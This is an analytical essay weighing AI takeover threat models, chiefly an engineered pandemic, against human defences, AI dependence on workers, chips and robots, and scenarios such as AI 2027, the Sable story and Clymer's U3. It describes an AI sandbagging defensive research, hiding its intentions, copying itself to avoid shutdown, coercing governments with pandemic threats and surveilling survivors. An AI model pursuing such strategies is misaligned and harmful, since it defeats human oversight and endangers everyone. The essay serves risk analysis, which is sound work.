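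An AI might not need superhuman persuasion to keep people from responding. Viliam, a commenter on Kokotajlo's post, guesses that fewer than 1% of people would be prepared, and that an AI could keep the number low by distracting people and making preparation seem embarrassing. It could then use other means to attack the few who had prepared. Intercept found that even without an AI's influence, potential customers and the public do not see clean air as urgent between pandemics. Attitudes would change quickly once people were dying, but equipping a country's buildings to clean the air would take more than a week.

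### Who would build the defences

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, makes a more basic objection in the comments. In *AI 2027*, new defensive technology comes from AI, and the best AIs all belong to one coalition. If a technology would block their takeover, those AIs could fail to invent it or produce a poor version. Like Yudkowsky, he expects a superintelligence to find a better plan than any a human can describe, so showing that one plan would fail does little to show that a takeover would fail.

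Tom Davidson, another researcher, replies that people might notice if the AI left out a good defence. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for their own 50. If the experts had a great idea that wasn't on the AI's list, that would be some evidence of misalignment, and the company could train the AI not to hold back. Davidson doubts that the company in the scenario would go to this much trouble, and he is unsure how much it would help.

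Kokotajlo thinks an AI could easily withhold defensive work. He argues that OpenAI could be pioneering company rules that prevent a dangerous concentration of power. It does less of this than he would like, but few people treat that as proof of bad intent, because they disagree about what it should be doing. An AI could likewise fund many impressive defensive projects and neglect the ones that would stop it. Lukas Finnveden objects that OpenAI would respond if most of civil society and the US government pressed it, and that a company's staff have that kind of power over their AI. Kokotajlo agrees for a company whose entire staff distrusts the AI, but he had been picturing one where the leaders trust it and a few employees lower down are worried.

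Demski's objection matters more for some defences than for others. People already know how to make filters and respirators and can test them with a particle counter, so an AI would find it hard to sabotage them unnoticed. It could more easily sabotage a new drug, or software that searches sewage samples for unfamiliar pathogens, because few people could check the work. This gives simple physical defences an advantage that Buterin's transmission arithmetic does not account for, although an AI could still argue against buying them.

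The commenters also disagree about how much a short lead would matter. Buterin says that if the world's strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put lamps, filters and sensors in buildings by then. Kokotajlo fears that an AI six months behind would lose because the leader would either think of something it had not or undermine its work. Davidson points out that building physical infrastructure takes years for everyone, including an AI planning a takeover, so six months should matter less. His argument is strongest if the attacker needs a lot of infrastructure before it can strike, and weak if the attacker already has what it needs while the defenders are still fitting filters.

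This dispute depends mostly on whether a capable AI exists that is not on the attacker's side. With such an AI, people could find sabotage, check software and respond to a new disease at roughly the attacker's speed; otherwise they would have only what they could build and understand themselves. Having several AI companies may not ensure that such an AI exists because, as Demski notes, they train their systems with similar methods and data. If five companies each had an independent 20% chance of producing a trustworthy AI, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 67%. If they all succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 20%.

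One commenter suggests that even a misaligned AI could side with humanity against its rivals in return for a large share of future resources. Davidson thinks people might be better than AIs at making such deals, because people can bind themselves through courts and laws, while an AI plotting a coup has already shown that it breaks promises. Only one AI would have to inform on the others. Thane Ruthenis replies that people could not enforce a bargain with a superintelligence, which would betray them once they stopped being useful. Finnveden favours offering deals but thinks there is a less than 50% chance that people would offer enough, even if doing so would save them. He also expects that once AIs pass some level of ability, people could no longer judge which one was telling the truth about the others.

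### Deterrence by partial failure

Buterin calls an all-out biological war with an AI extremely dangerous and does not predict an easy human victory. He argues that defences could be useful even if they would not win such a war. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high probability that its attack would partly fail might deter it from attacking.

We can write this as a condition. Let W be the value to the AI of winning, F the value of what it would have left after a failed attack, and S the value of carrying on peacefully. If the AI simply maximises expected value, it attacks only when its probability of success is greater than

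(S − F) ÷ (W − F).

Suppose an AI values winning at 100 and a failed attack at 0. If it values its future under peace at 80, it would attack only if its chance of success were above 80%. If it expects its makers to replace it soon, and so values peace at only 10, it would attack at any chance above 10%. Deterrence therefore works best on an AI that expects a secure future. The desperate AIs Sotala describes, which attack early because a stronger rival is coming, would be much harder to deter.

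Deterrence also depends on what the survivors could do. If a failed attack left the AI with its robots and factories intact, F might be 60, and a secure AI would need only a 50% chance of success. In *AI 2027*, the AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories before it attacks. A few million survivors might be unable to do serious damage to that AI, but they would be a serious threat to one that depended on a dozen buildings and the public electricity supply.

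A secure AI could also postpone the attack and spend the intervening years weakening the defences that deterred it. Buterin would count the delay as a benefit because he expects the defences to improve as people have more time to work on them, but this again assumes that the AI is not in charge of building them.

### Cutting the power to the data centres

People could also respond by attacking the AI itself. If it ran in only a few known data centres, cutting their power or bombing them might stop it within hours.

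An AI that had spread would be much harder to stop. Vox notes that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres at once, and that a rogue AI trying to avoid shutdown would quickly copy itself to every server it could reach. Stopping it might then mean shutting down large parts of the internet.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme measures that someone could take alone and at short notice against an AI already distributed around the world: setting off a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the internet worldwide, and using specialised "tool AI" to fight the rogue system. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), Vermeer found none of them reliable. They could cause catastrophic collateral damage and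 might provoke nuclear retaliation, and the internet can't be turned off from any central point.

These findings apply to a late stage, when the AI has copies everywhere. Even then, a copy on a few scattered servers would have less computing power than the original had with whole data centres, and it might be too slow or too limited to manage a war. Destroying the largest sites could therefore be worthwhile even if the AI survived, provided that people knew which sites mattered.

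To respond to an attack by an AI, people would first have to know that an AI was responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior national security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Correctly attributing the attack emerged as a key need. A pandemic could be even harder to attribute, because people can detect a disease without knowing who made it. Governments might suspect a natural outbreak, a laboratory accident or a hostile state. If they blamed each other, the weeks of warning that an epidemic gives could pass without anyone checking data centres for a rogue AI.

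Even a government that suspected an AI of causing the pandemic would hesitate to shut down the computers and networks the AI runs on, because hospitals, food distribution and vaccine research rely on them too. A shutdown during a pandemic would kill people, so officials would first want to be sure that an AI was responsible, and the AI could do a lot to keep them in doubt.

### What people had built by 2026

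Yudkowsky doubts that defences arrive before the disasters they are meant to prevent. In the same discussion, he notes that he has not yet read Buterin's essay and asks why nobody built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. He adds that even COVID-19 did not lead governments to end risky virus research, let alone invest massively in prevention.

By 2026, defence had funding and more interest from AI companies than before, but most of the work was at an early stage. In July, Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) announced a programme with its sister company Isomorphic Labs to help prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. Google DeepMind had formed more than 15 partnerships with governments, biosecurity organisations and research groups over the previous year. It is using its AI to make analysing genetic samples cheaper and is giving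 trusted researchers access to its latest systems for designing vaccines. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that Google treats this access as a restricted, low-risk release. Isomorphic Labs has set up a team to design drugs quickly during an outbreak. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* launched a similar plan for earlier detection and faster countermeasures.

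These programmes could help a great deal against a natural pandemic or a human attacker. Demski's objection applies if the attacker is a misaligned AI, because the help would come from the most advanced AI systems. The programmes also do little to improve the air in buildings, which accounts for the largest factor in Buterin's example.

Intercept, a fund backed by Stripe, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and others, is working on cleaning indoor air. It says that most of the technology already exists and removes pathogens in controlled tests, but that there is too little evidence that it reduces infections in real buildings. Even fire sprinklers are in only about 40% of commercial buildings in the United States. The fund also hopes to have mid-stage trial results for existing preventative drug candidates in three to four years, but the drugs most likely to meet its targets will probably take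 more than five to seven years to reach the market.

The US government has funded work on both antiviral drugs and clean indoor air. In August, BARDA (2026), the US agency that funds medical countermeasures, chose nine winners in the concept stage of a competition for broad-spectrum antivirals and raised the total funding to $150 million. The government is also spending $150 million on technology for clean indoor air, according to SEJ's *Buildings May Soon Have ‘Immune Systems’ That Fight Airborne Disease*. One prototype from that work could detect a dust mite allergen. The University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC) has one of two teams sharing about $1 million to test how well far-UVC light works on the droplets people actually breathe out.

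Cost would limit the use of even the equipment already on sale. Kaufman finds that in a small room, the cheapest lamp and the cheapest filter each cost $53 over five years for every extra air change per hour. But people tend to unplug noisy filters, and running the filter at half speed to make it quieter doubles that cost. In a hall eight times the size, the lamp costs $230 and the filter, at half speed, $848. A reader in Nigeria replied that the $500 lamp would cost more than nine months of the minimum wage there. If that is typical of poorer countries, much of the world would be outside the protected share in the table above.

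Respirators are cheaper, but they have to be stockpiled before the emergency. *The Four Pillars* estimated that a determined effort could protect critical workers in the United States by the end of 2027 for less than $500 million. GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a July newsletter from groups working on catastrophic biological risk, reports no progress on stockpiles beyond a workshop on how to prepare them.

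Officials disagree about how ready the United States is. In Axios' *A convergence of biological risks*, a former senior health official from the Trump administration says AI and biotechnology give the country a better chance against a pandemic than it had in 2020, and the health department describes the country as fully equipped. The same article calls the American public-health sector "hollowed-out".

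## What an AI would still need people for

An AI that released a plague could still fail even if nobody stopped the disease, because its computers depend on people and each death may remove a worker it needs. Nanotechnological replicators, unlike a pathogen, can manufacture things as well as kill, so each new one adds to the labor available to the AI.

Essential workers would start falling ill or staying at home long before everyone was dead, so the AI would face the most dangerous part of its conflict with humans while its power supply was failing.

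### The case that killing everyone is suicide

*A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, an essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, opens with Yudkowsky's image of everyone falling over dead within the same second. (TAI, or transformative AI, is AI powerful enough to change society profoundly.) It argues that both sides can lose a conflict, and that if everyone died suddenly in a society like today's, the AI would probably not last long either.

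Electricity is the most urgent need. People run the power plants and manufacture replacements for the grid's many parts when they break. The AI also needs chips. AI Impacts puts the lifetime of a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI systems, at about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with steps spread around the world and only a few important companies at each. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the minds of engineers who learned it through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

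The grid would fail first, probably within days or weeks of losing its operators and fuel deliveries, while the chips would take years to fail. If every chip lasted exactly six years and the chips in use were evenly spread in age, a sixth of them would fail each year. With nobody making more, half would be gone in three years and all in six.

The assumption of evenly spread ages is unfavourable to the AI. Companies have been installing more AI chips every year, so most of the chips in use are fairly new. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the number installed had doubled every year.

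| Years since the last chip was made | Chips left, if ages are evenly spread | Chips left, if installations had doubled yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 98% |
| 2 | 67% | 95% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% |
| 4 | 33% | 76% |
| 5 | 17% | 51% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% |

If the chips were newer on average, most of the losses would come later, but the last chips would still run out at the same time. In practice, some chips would last longer than six years, since data centres often retire working chips when better ones come out. An AI that had secured its electricity would therefore have several years to learn to make chips.

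### Four objections

AI Impacts considers four objections, and the first is that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out how to do everything itself. The group accepts that this is possible but replies that the AI could not be confident without trying, and would be staking its future on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as ours would reduce the risk but not remove it, since most people have such hands and still find skilled work hard to learn.

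This reply is good against an AI that can wait, but weaker against a desperate one, which has little to lose by taking the risk. The AI would also not need every skill on the first day, only before it ran out of working chips.

The second objection is that the AI could test its skills first. AI Impacts answers that people would notice an AI making chips or running a power grid much more easily than they could detect a hidden goal, because it is hard to tell whether a superintelligence is lying. The group adds that asking an AI to show that it could rebuild itself would be obviously dangerous.

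The objection is stronger than the answer here. Testing would expose the AI only if people found the tests suspicious, and chip makers are already trying to build factories that run without workers. They are, in effect, making the dangerous request themselves, one piece at a time. An AI could let them continue and learn whether each piece worked while hiding only its intentions, but it would have to wait for the industry to finish.

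Third, the AI might coerce or persuade skilled people to work for it until it had learned their skills. AI Impacts thinks this would be much harder than winning over a small group, because the AI would need the cooperation of all the relevant people, who are spread across the world. This objection seems too strong as an argument against AI control. Power-station engineers already go to work every day without being forced to, and they would probably continue if they didn't know that a misaligned AI was benefiting. But the objection works well against a plague, which would kill the engineers along with everyone else or give them a reason to stay at home. An AI that wanted to keep them would need a way to protect them, so it would not yet have killed everyone.

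The last objection is that the AI might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts replies that the usual argument for why an AI would kill everyone assumes the AI has long-term goals, which it can pursue only if it survives. Without such goals, it has less reason to seize resources and remove the people in its way. The group concedes that some people commit murder and then suicide, and that an AI might do something similar.

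An AI with a short-term goal, or a badly mistaken idea of what it could survive, might still kill everyone. But that possibility doesn't support the claim that disease would give the AI control of the world.

### Partial solutions

A reader commenting on the essay agrees that an AI seeking power would need people for some time, but thinks the interesting question is how long. The commenter says the essay doesn't help answer this because AI Impacts did not try to imagine being the AI and wanting to solve these problems, and so missed obvious partial solutions and overstated the problems.

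The comment gives no examples, but one is that an AI could run fewer copies of itself. If the ages of its chips were evenly spread, they would have an average of three years' use left. The AI could make them last about 30 years by running a tenth at a time and keeping the rest switched off, provided that unused chips did not deteriorate. It could power them from solar panels, which often last for decades and need no fuel, and take spare parts from the data centres it had closed. It would also not need the most advanced chips. Today's supply chain exists to make huge numbers of very good chips cheaply, but an AI with no customers could use a simpler process, even if it was slow and wasteful.

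In a January 2026 post, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, suggests that AIs could at first make their own software more efficient and so fit more copies of themselves onto the same hardware.

These possibilities weaken the argument considerably. A small AI that used little power might survive for decades on a few solar-powered sites after the last power station stopped, and it could spend that time learning to make chips. However, nearly all of these possibilities require something that can move and use tools. Even the small AI would need robots to clean the panels, replace failed chips and carry parts between sites, and the robots would have to be able to repair one another. With so little computing power, the AI would also be a weaker opponent for any survivors.

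### Why robots matter more than the weapon

Because of this need for robots, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* puts infrastructure at the core of the scenario rather than the weapon. Without robots, an AI could kill everyone and itself, or it could rule the world by keeping people alive to work for it. An AI that wants to run a world without people can choose among many weapons, but it must have machines to replace human labour.

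The author expects that, without nanotechnology, robots would build more robots until they formed an industry comparable in size to the whole world economy. Some would probably be humanoid, because they would have to operate machinery designed for people. Chip factories would be the hardest part. The author guesses, without a supporting calculation, that this might take around a year, and admits that it could be difficult to hide.

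Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, factories and robots they need, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The definition covers what people have built as well as what the AI can do. An AI might be clever enough to run a power station through robots and still not qualify because nobody had put robots in power stations. Cotra writes that AIs that wiped out humanity before reaching this point would also destroy themselves.

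She also expects a period when nobody can tell whether the AIs have become self-sufficient, because robots will do most of the work and it will be unclear how easily the last few human workers could be replaced. An AI planning an attack might not know either. A factory can run for months without its one remaining technician and then stop when something breaks that only the technician knew how to fix.

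#### How many people, and for how long

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

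Much of the disagreement is about whether robots are limited by their hardware as well as their software. Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are of little use mainly because their AI isn't good enough, so better AI could quite suddenly make existing designs useful. Lee thinks the hardware is inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week can't replace a worker, however intelligent its software. Once a robot can do everything a person can, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable ones.

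Lee also raises the problem of unwritten knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies will already have trained AI on much of this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable, and that a generally capable AI could learn the rest from textbooks and by trial and error. Her first point again relies on people having done the preparation. Her second depends on how fast an AI can learn from experiments that take time, and titotal disagreed with Yudkowsky and Soares on the same question about nanotechnology.

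Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to measure the number and track it as it falls. The number matters for coercion because an AI that depends on tens of millions of people has to keep a large part of the economy working, while one that depended on a few hundred would need only a small group of willing or frightened helpers. Lee doubts the number could fall that low before robots can do everything, because the jobs that are hard to automate are scattered. If an AI needs a mineral from a particular mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines can't.

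Cotra adds that AI might never need a vast army of humanoid robots, because a superintelligence could direct laboratory work that led to small, self-replicating, partly biological machines. Such machines would be nanotechnology, or something close to it, which this scenario was supposed not to require.

### Robots and chip factories in 2026

Robot production was growing very fast in 2026, from a low base. The research firm IDC estimates that manufacturers shipped close to 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of the year, more than five times as many as a year earlier (Sellers, 2026, *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*). Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, gives a slightly lower count. IDC estimates that about 70% of the 25,000 went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and data-collection centres, which leaves roughly 7,500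 for practical work.

Sellers points out that the robots that worked each did one task in one controlled area. One model, Digit, had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia, and in another company's facilities it handled about 25,000 with roughly 98% accuracy. BMW used humanoids for 11 months to load sheet-metal parts at a car plant. In January, Mondo's *Koliko su humanoidni roboti danas zapravo korisni*, summarising a report in *Nature*, described factory humanoids that could do one or two things by themselves and often needed a remote human operator to take over when they failed. An AI that had killed everyone would no longer have those operators.

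If an AI population needed 20 million robots, one for each person in a modest version of Cotra's guess, manufacturers would take 400 years to make them at the early 2026 pace of about 50,000 a year. IDC expects annual shipments to exceed 750,000 by 2030, which would reduce the time to about 27 years. If production doubled every year from 2026, the total would pass 20 million in 2034. Robots can work around the clock, so an AI might need fewer, but they also wear out, and the calculation assumes that each one is as capable as the worker it replaces. Sellers reports that the research firm Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to be using humanoids in production for manufacturing or supply chains by 2028.

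Samsung reportedly wants unmanned chip factories by 2030, partly to weaken its union's bargaining power after a dispute over bonuses (Saleem, *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage*, 2026). SK Hynix, another Korean chip maker, plans to open its first "fully autonomous" factory in 2027 (Dong-Ilbo, *‘AI 공장장’이 반도체 설계-제조 총괄… 숙련공 노하우도 익힌다*, 2026). A month after that report, an SK Hynix executive gave 2030 as the target (Asia Business Daily, *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030*, 2026). The two dates may refer to different stages of the project.

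Companies were also trying to capture the knowledge that AI Impacts and Lee consider hard to copy. SK Hynix's parent group was testing a system in its energy, chemical, shipbuilding and battery businesses that records veteran workers' decisions, such as when to stop production and when to only keep watching. Dong-A Ilbo reports that the group wanted to keep these skills after the workers retired and later make them available through AI agents. If it succeeds, the group will have made AI somewhat less dependent on people, for ordinary business reasons.

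SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, says that routine maintenance in chip factories still relies heavily on manual work and that this is a key obstacle to full autonomy. In a survey, 79 industry representatives estimated that automating it would take 8.23 years on average, and about half said ten (Asia Business Daily, *Semiconductor Industry*). In November, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were reportedly still working on a common standard for charging the mobile robots in their factories (Chen, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*).

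SEMI blames the delay on equipment not designed for robots to handle and on manufacturers' inconsistent data, not on the limits of robot technology. An AI designing a new factory might avoid both problems, so the eight-year figure is a poor guide to how long a superintelligence would take. It is better evidence of how much automation would already be in place if an AI attacked soon. A factory without workers would still need gases, spare parts and machines from hundreds of suppliers, which have less money and less reason to automate than chip makers do.

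### The disease in the Sable story

Yudkowsky and Soares, who are best known for the nanotechnology example, faced the same dependence on people when they wrote a takeover story for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the story, as summarized in SuperSummary's study guide, a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself and runs it in secret. Sable is not yet a superintelligence. It can't safely make itself more intelligent, because further training might change its goals and it doesn't understand its own workings well enough to prevent that.

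Sable uses an engineered disease to weaken people's control and keep another company from building a competitor, without wrecking the technology Sable runs on. The disease causes cancer, and the best hope of a cure is a treatment that AI designs for each patient. The world turns over every GPU to a smaller version of Sable, which leaves none for building rivals. Because people need Sable's help to survive, it can also choose whom to save, including the workers who keep its data centres running.

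Six months after the outbreak, 10% of humanity has died, and so many jobs are empty that nobody resists automation. The cancers return a year later. Factories begin to produce humanoid robots to replace the dead, and they build more as more people die. I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review* gives a similar account, in which the disease makes people depend on AI while Sable gradually secures its position. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* says only that Sable kills off humanity with the disease, and omits that the disease is useful to Sable because it does not kill everyone at once.

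This plot addresses several of AI Impacts' points. Sable keeps skilled people alive while it needs them, gets them to cooperate by offering a cure, and tests its robots openly on a public that is grateful for them. But besides the disease, the plot requires that people go on trusting the AI that treats them, that nobody with the power to intervene discovers where the disease came from, and that robots arrive fast enough to replace the dead. A death toll of 10% would be about 820 million people today. One robot for every hundred deaths would be 8.2 million robots, which would take more than 160 years to build at the pace of early 2026. The robot industry in the story is more advanced than that, and Sable has been promoting robotics research since before the outbreak.

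Yudkowsky and Soares do not regard the slow pace as necessary. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, they say they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario from among the plausible ones. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself, they write, and the story could then have skipped the disease and gone straight to superintelligence. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they call the plot one arbitrary route among many to the same end, so it does not imply that an AI must keep people alive for years. It does show that they thought a plausible AI that could not make that leap would have to preserve its workforce first and replace it gradually.

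Sable depends on people until the last chapter of the story. Three years after leaving the laboratory, it comes to understand its own workings and makes itself superintelligent, while a dwindling human population still maintains the infrastructure alongside the robots. Within about a week it has the beginnings of a molecular industry, and the machines that follow can double in number as often as once an hour. The remaining people die either because Sable kills them deliberately or because its power plants overheat the planet. Even in this story, disease and humanoid robots only keep the AI going until it has nanotechnology, which lets it do without people.

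## Sudden victory or a longer conflict

In the Sable story, people keep the AI's power stations running for years after the disease appears. In *AI 2027*, the disease comes last and kills most people within hours. An engineered pandemic can therefore play at least three roles in a takeover. An AI might use it as an opening attack while governments and armies still function, as a final step once it controls governments and industry, or as a way to coerce people whose work it still needs.

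| Place of the disease | Is the victory sudden? | Can people contest it? | When would they know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening attack | No. The outbreak begins a war that the AI still has to win. | Yes, with whatever armies and industry survive. | Usually within weeks, though they may not know that an AI is responsible. |
| Final step | The deaths may be sudden, but the AI won control earlier. | Yes, before the AI gains control, and hardly at all afterwards. | Possibly years before the attack, if they believe the warning signs. |
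| Coercion | No. It lasts for as long as the AI needs people. | Yes, by refusing to work or by attacking the AI, at great risk. | At once if the AI makes an open threat, and perhaps never if it hides its part in the disease. |

### An opening attack

In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, the AI safety researcher Clymer imagines a war in which disease is the AI's first open attack. He calls the story his worst nightmare, not a prediction. An AI called U3 secretly gains control of its developer's data centres and spreads to those of other countries. It acquires the means to bring down modern society with disease, but Clymer writes that this "would not guarantee victory". Submarine crews would survive, as would pilots who reached shelters in time, and they could bomb the AI's new industrial bases before it built up its strength.

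U3 therefore weakens its opponents first. It tricks the United States and China into a war, and within two weeks they have used up most of their long-range conventional missiles. It had hoped for a nuclear war, but officials grow suspicious and the fighting does not escalate that far. When the disease appears, broadcasters identify it as an engineered weapon within a day or two. The attack leads the United States and China to end their conflict and sign an emergency treaty against the pandemic and whoever is behind it.

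Once a fifth of humanity is dead, U3 reveals itself to the heads of state and offers them treatment in exchange for surrender. Russia accepts. The United States and China ignore the offer, fire nuclear missiles at Russian cities and search satellite images for U3's bases. For a while U3 appears to be losing, but it wins because it can manufacture new weapons and the old armies have lost the experts who made and repaired theirs. By January 2027, about half a year after the outbreak, 3% of the world's population is still alive, or roughly 250 million people.

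The opening attack thus turns into coercion and does not end in extinction. U3 relies on human recruits, whom it has protected from the disease, and robots do not outnumber human workers until 2031. By then U3 could kill everyone, but it retains a trace of its early moral training and keeps the survivors alive under glass domes.

One reader of the story objects that a pandemic from nowhere would make people suspect AI, and that an enraged public would destroy it. The reader also thinks the surviving 3% could not keep the necessary industry running. The survivors outnumber the tens of millions of people who, by Cotra's guess, sustain today's AI systems, but they are starving and scattered, and few would have the right skills. U3 avoids this problem by filling bases on every major continent with machinery and computer hardware before it attacks. So much construction would be hard to keep secret,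 and one of the main attractions of nanotechnology was that it avoided such visible preparation.

### A final step

In *AI 2027*, humans lose control long before anyone falls ill. In December 2027, the leading AI could plausibly launch a coup but holds back, because people could probably still "pull the plug". It prefers to make itself indispensable to politicians, officials and military leaders. According to the scenario, that month is probably the last in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future. The attack comes two and a half years later, in mid-2030. By then, political institutions are "too thoroughly captured" to resist effectively, and most people would not want to resist anyway. AI 2027's *Summary* adds that the AI releases the disease only after people have helped it build enough robots.

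The disease kills people in this story, but the AI wins because it already controls the governments, factories and army. It could have killed people in other ways, or taken what it wanted and left them alive. Even if the disease had failed in half the world, the AI would have kept its robots. Without the captured governments, the same disease would have been only the first attack, and the AI would have had to fight the survivors for control.

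People in the scenario also receive plenty of warning, and they contest the takeover. In September 2027, the company's researchers find signs that the AI is working against them, and in October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. European leaders demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. A committee of company and government representatives then votes 6–4 to keep using the system.

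After that, a slow takeover is nearly as hard to see as a fast one, because the worried researchers have predicted disasters that never arrived and each quiet week makes everyone else more confident. Still, a takeover that lasts two and a half years gives people many more chances to notice something, or to change their minds, than an attack that lasts a second.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a similar course in general terms. People hand important decisions to AI, gradually lose influence, and eventually have no realistic means of regaining it. No acute disaster has to occur. Handing over decisions does not in itself make the loss permanent, because people may still be able to replace the system or take the decisions back. By this test, the turning point in *AI 2027* comes when people can no longer shut the AI down, and an observer might find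 that point very hard to identify.

The forum post that listed five properties of a sudden attack offers a plan in which the AI controls much less beforehand. It has three steps:

1. The AI takes over one country, ruling through human figureheads because nobody would welcome it openly.
2. It builds an industry of robots there.
3. It attacks the rest of humanity with a combination of disease, nuclear weapons and drones.

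The disease would be the final step against people in the captured country, but for everyone else it would be an opening attack by a heavily armed state. The post's author thinks the AI would be most vulnerable to foreign strikes during the second step, and points out that the delay would let other AIs take over other countries, perhaps leaving two AI powers facing each other. The author also suggests that quietly gaining power in more countries might work better than fighting them later. That approach would be closer to the scenario in *AI 2027*.

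A reader of the post doubts that the AI would need secrecy and describes a gradual takeover that requires no disease. Companies would gladly buy data centres that robots maintain, and the robot part of the economy would outgrow the human part over time. When the AI wanted people's land, it might outbid them for it, and they would have as little chance to organise as English villagers had when landlords enclosed the commons.

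### Coercion

An AI might gain more by threatening a pandemic than by causing one. The researcher Carl Shulman argues this in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He says an AI able to kill most of humanity would have a deterrent comparable to a nuclear superpower's. A government that caught the AI misbehaving and wanted to destroy its data centres would have to risk the lives of most of its citizens. Shulman doesn't think the threat would be enough to take over the world, but it might hold off many countermeasures while the AI built robots that could survive without people.

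Patel asks whether governments might rather lose most of their people than lose all power to an AI. Shulman answers that leaders would be choosing between certain death now and an uncertain promise of good treatment. They could also accept the AI's demands for now and hope to catch up later.

An AI that still depended on human labour would probably destroy itself by carrying out such a threat, so leaders might think it was bluffing. But nuclear threats have the same weakness, and governments have generally been unwilling to test them. Shulman also suspects that mutual destruction would deter an AI less than it deters people. Training constantly creates and discards copies of an AI, so the resulting system might accept losing most of its copies, provided a few survived with the equipment to rebuild industry. He concedes that, with present technology, this equipment would have to be very large.

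Like U3, the AI could also let people see that those who surrender receive treatment while those who resist die. Every government learns from either kind of open coercion that it has an enemy. Sable avoids this by hiding its part in the disease.

Shulman expects human factions to do much of the AI's work. Countries that had fallen behind in AI might supply it with land and workers in return for advanced technology, partly because they feared a rival would accept if they refused. He compares this to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, in which most of the soldiers who overthrew the Aztecs were their local enemies, whom the Spanish later subjugated as well.

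The conquest also shows how long such a conflict can last. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519, and in the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of their capital with heavy losses. That autumn, an epidemic that had arrived with the Europeans struck the city and killed many of the defenders, including their new ruler. The Spanish and their allies still had to besiege the city, which fell in August 1521.

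### A war that people could fight and still lose

Kokotajlo accepts part of Vitalik Buterin's objection to the clean strike in *AI 2027*. He can imagine a messy war instead, but he still calls the situation "pretty grim for humanity" if the first superintelligence is deceptive and has won the trust of both its developer and the US government. It would be more skilled than its opponents and would start from a stronger position.

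Buterin and Kokotajlo can both be right. If people could use clean air, respirators and local police forces to survive the first attack and fight back, they could contest the conflict even if the sides were unevenly matched. The Aztecs resisted conquest for two years and won a major battle before they lost everything. But evidence that an AI would probably win a war doesn't show that it would win in a day.

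An AI could have one of the two advantages Kokotajlo lists, skill and cards, without the other. If it had escaped onto a few rented servers, for example, it might be more skilled than people but have much worse cards. Shulman notes that people can physically destroy an AI's servers until it either controls human society or has infrastructure that works without us. Kokotajlo is pessimistic about a war with an AI that already has a government's trust and, by the time it attacks, robot armies built by the two largest economies. His pessimism therefore comes mostly from what the AI gains before the war. A reader who doubts that people would hand over so much has reason to be more hopeful about the war.

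Patel points out that the Taliban and the Viet Cong outlasted a far better-armed opponent. Shulman replies that the United States could destroy any fixed position in those wars but could not stop people from fighting in small groups within its legal and ethical limits. An AI might have no such limits. It could also watch everyone through the cameras and microphones in billions of smartphones and kill anyone who began to rebel. Shulman concludes that a late uprising would fail, and that people would have to prevent the takeover much earlier.

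This reply is strongest if the AI has taken over a society that still works. After a plague like the one in Clymer's story, phones would run out of power and their networks would fail. That would make it harder for people to organise, but the AI would also have destroyed much of its own surveillance system, even if it still had satellites and drones.

### Whether an AI could take its time

The RAND team thought an AI would struggle to kill the last isolated communities. The campaign group that replied says this difficulty hardly matters, because conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. It gives the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, after which the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The group argues that once an AI had control, it could finish the killing by any method and at any speed. One member adds that it would have billions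 of years to do so.

A reader of the three-step plan similarly argues that the AI need only weaken civilisation until it is no longer a threat, and can deal with the remaining people when they become a nuisance. Viliam, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, argues that survivors hidden in bunkers would not be a serious problem, because to win the war they would have to build an economy stronger than the AI's, and the AI would notice them as soon as they tried.

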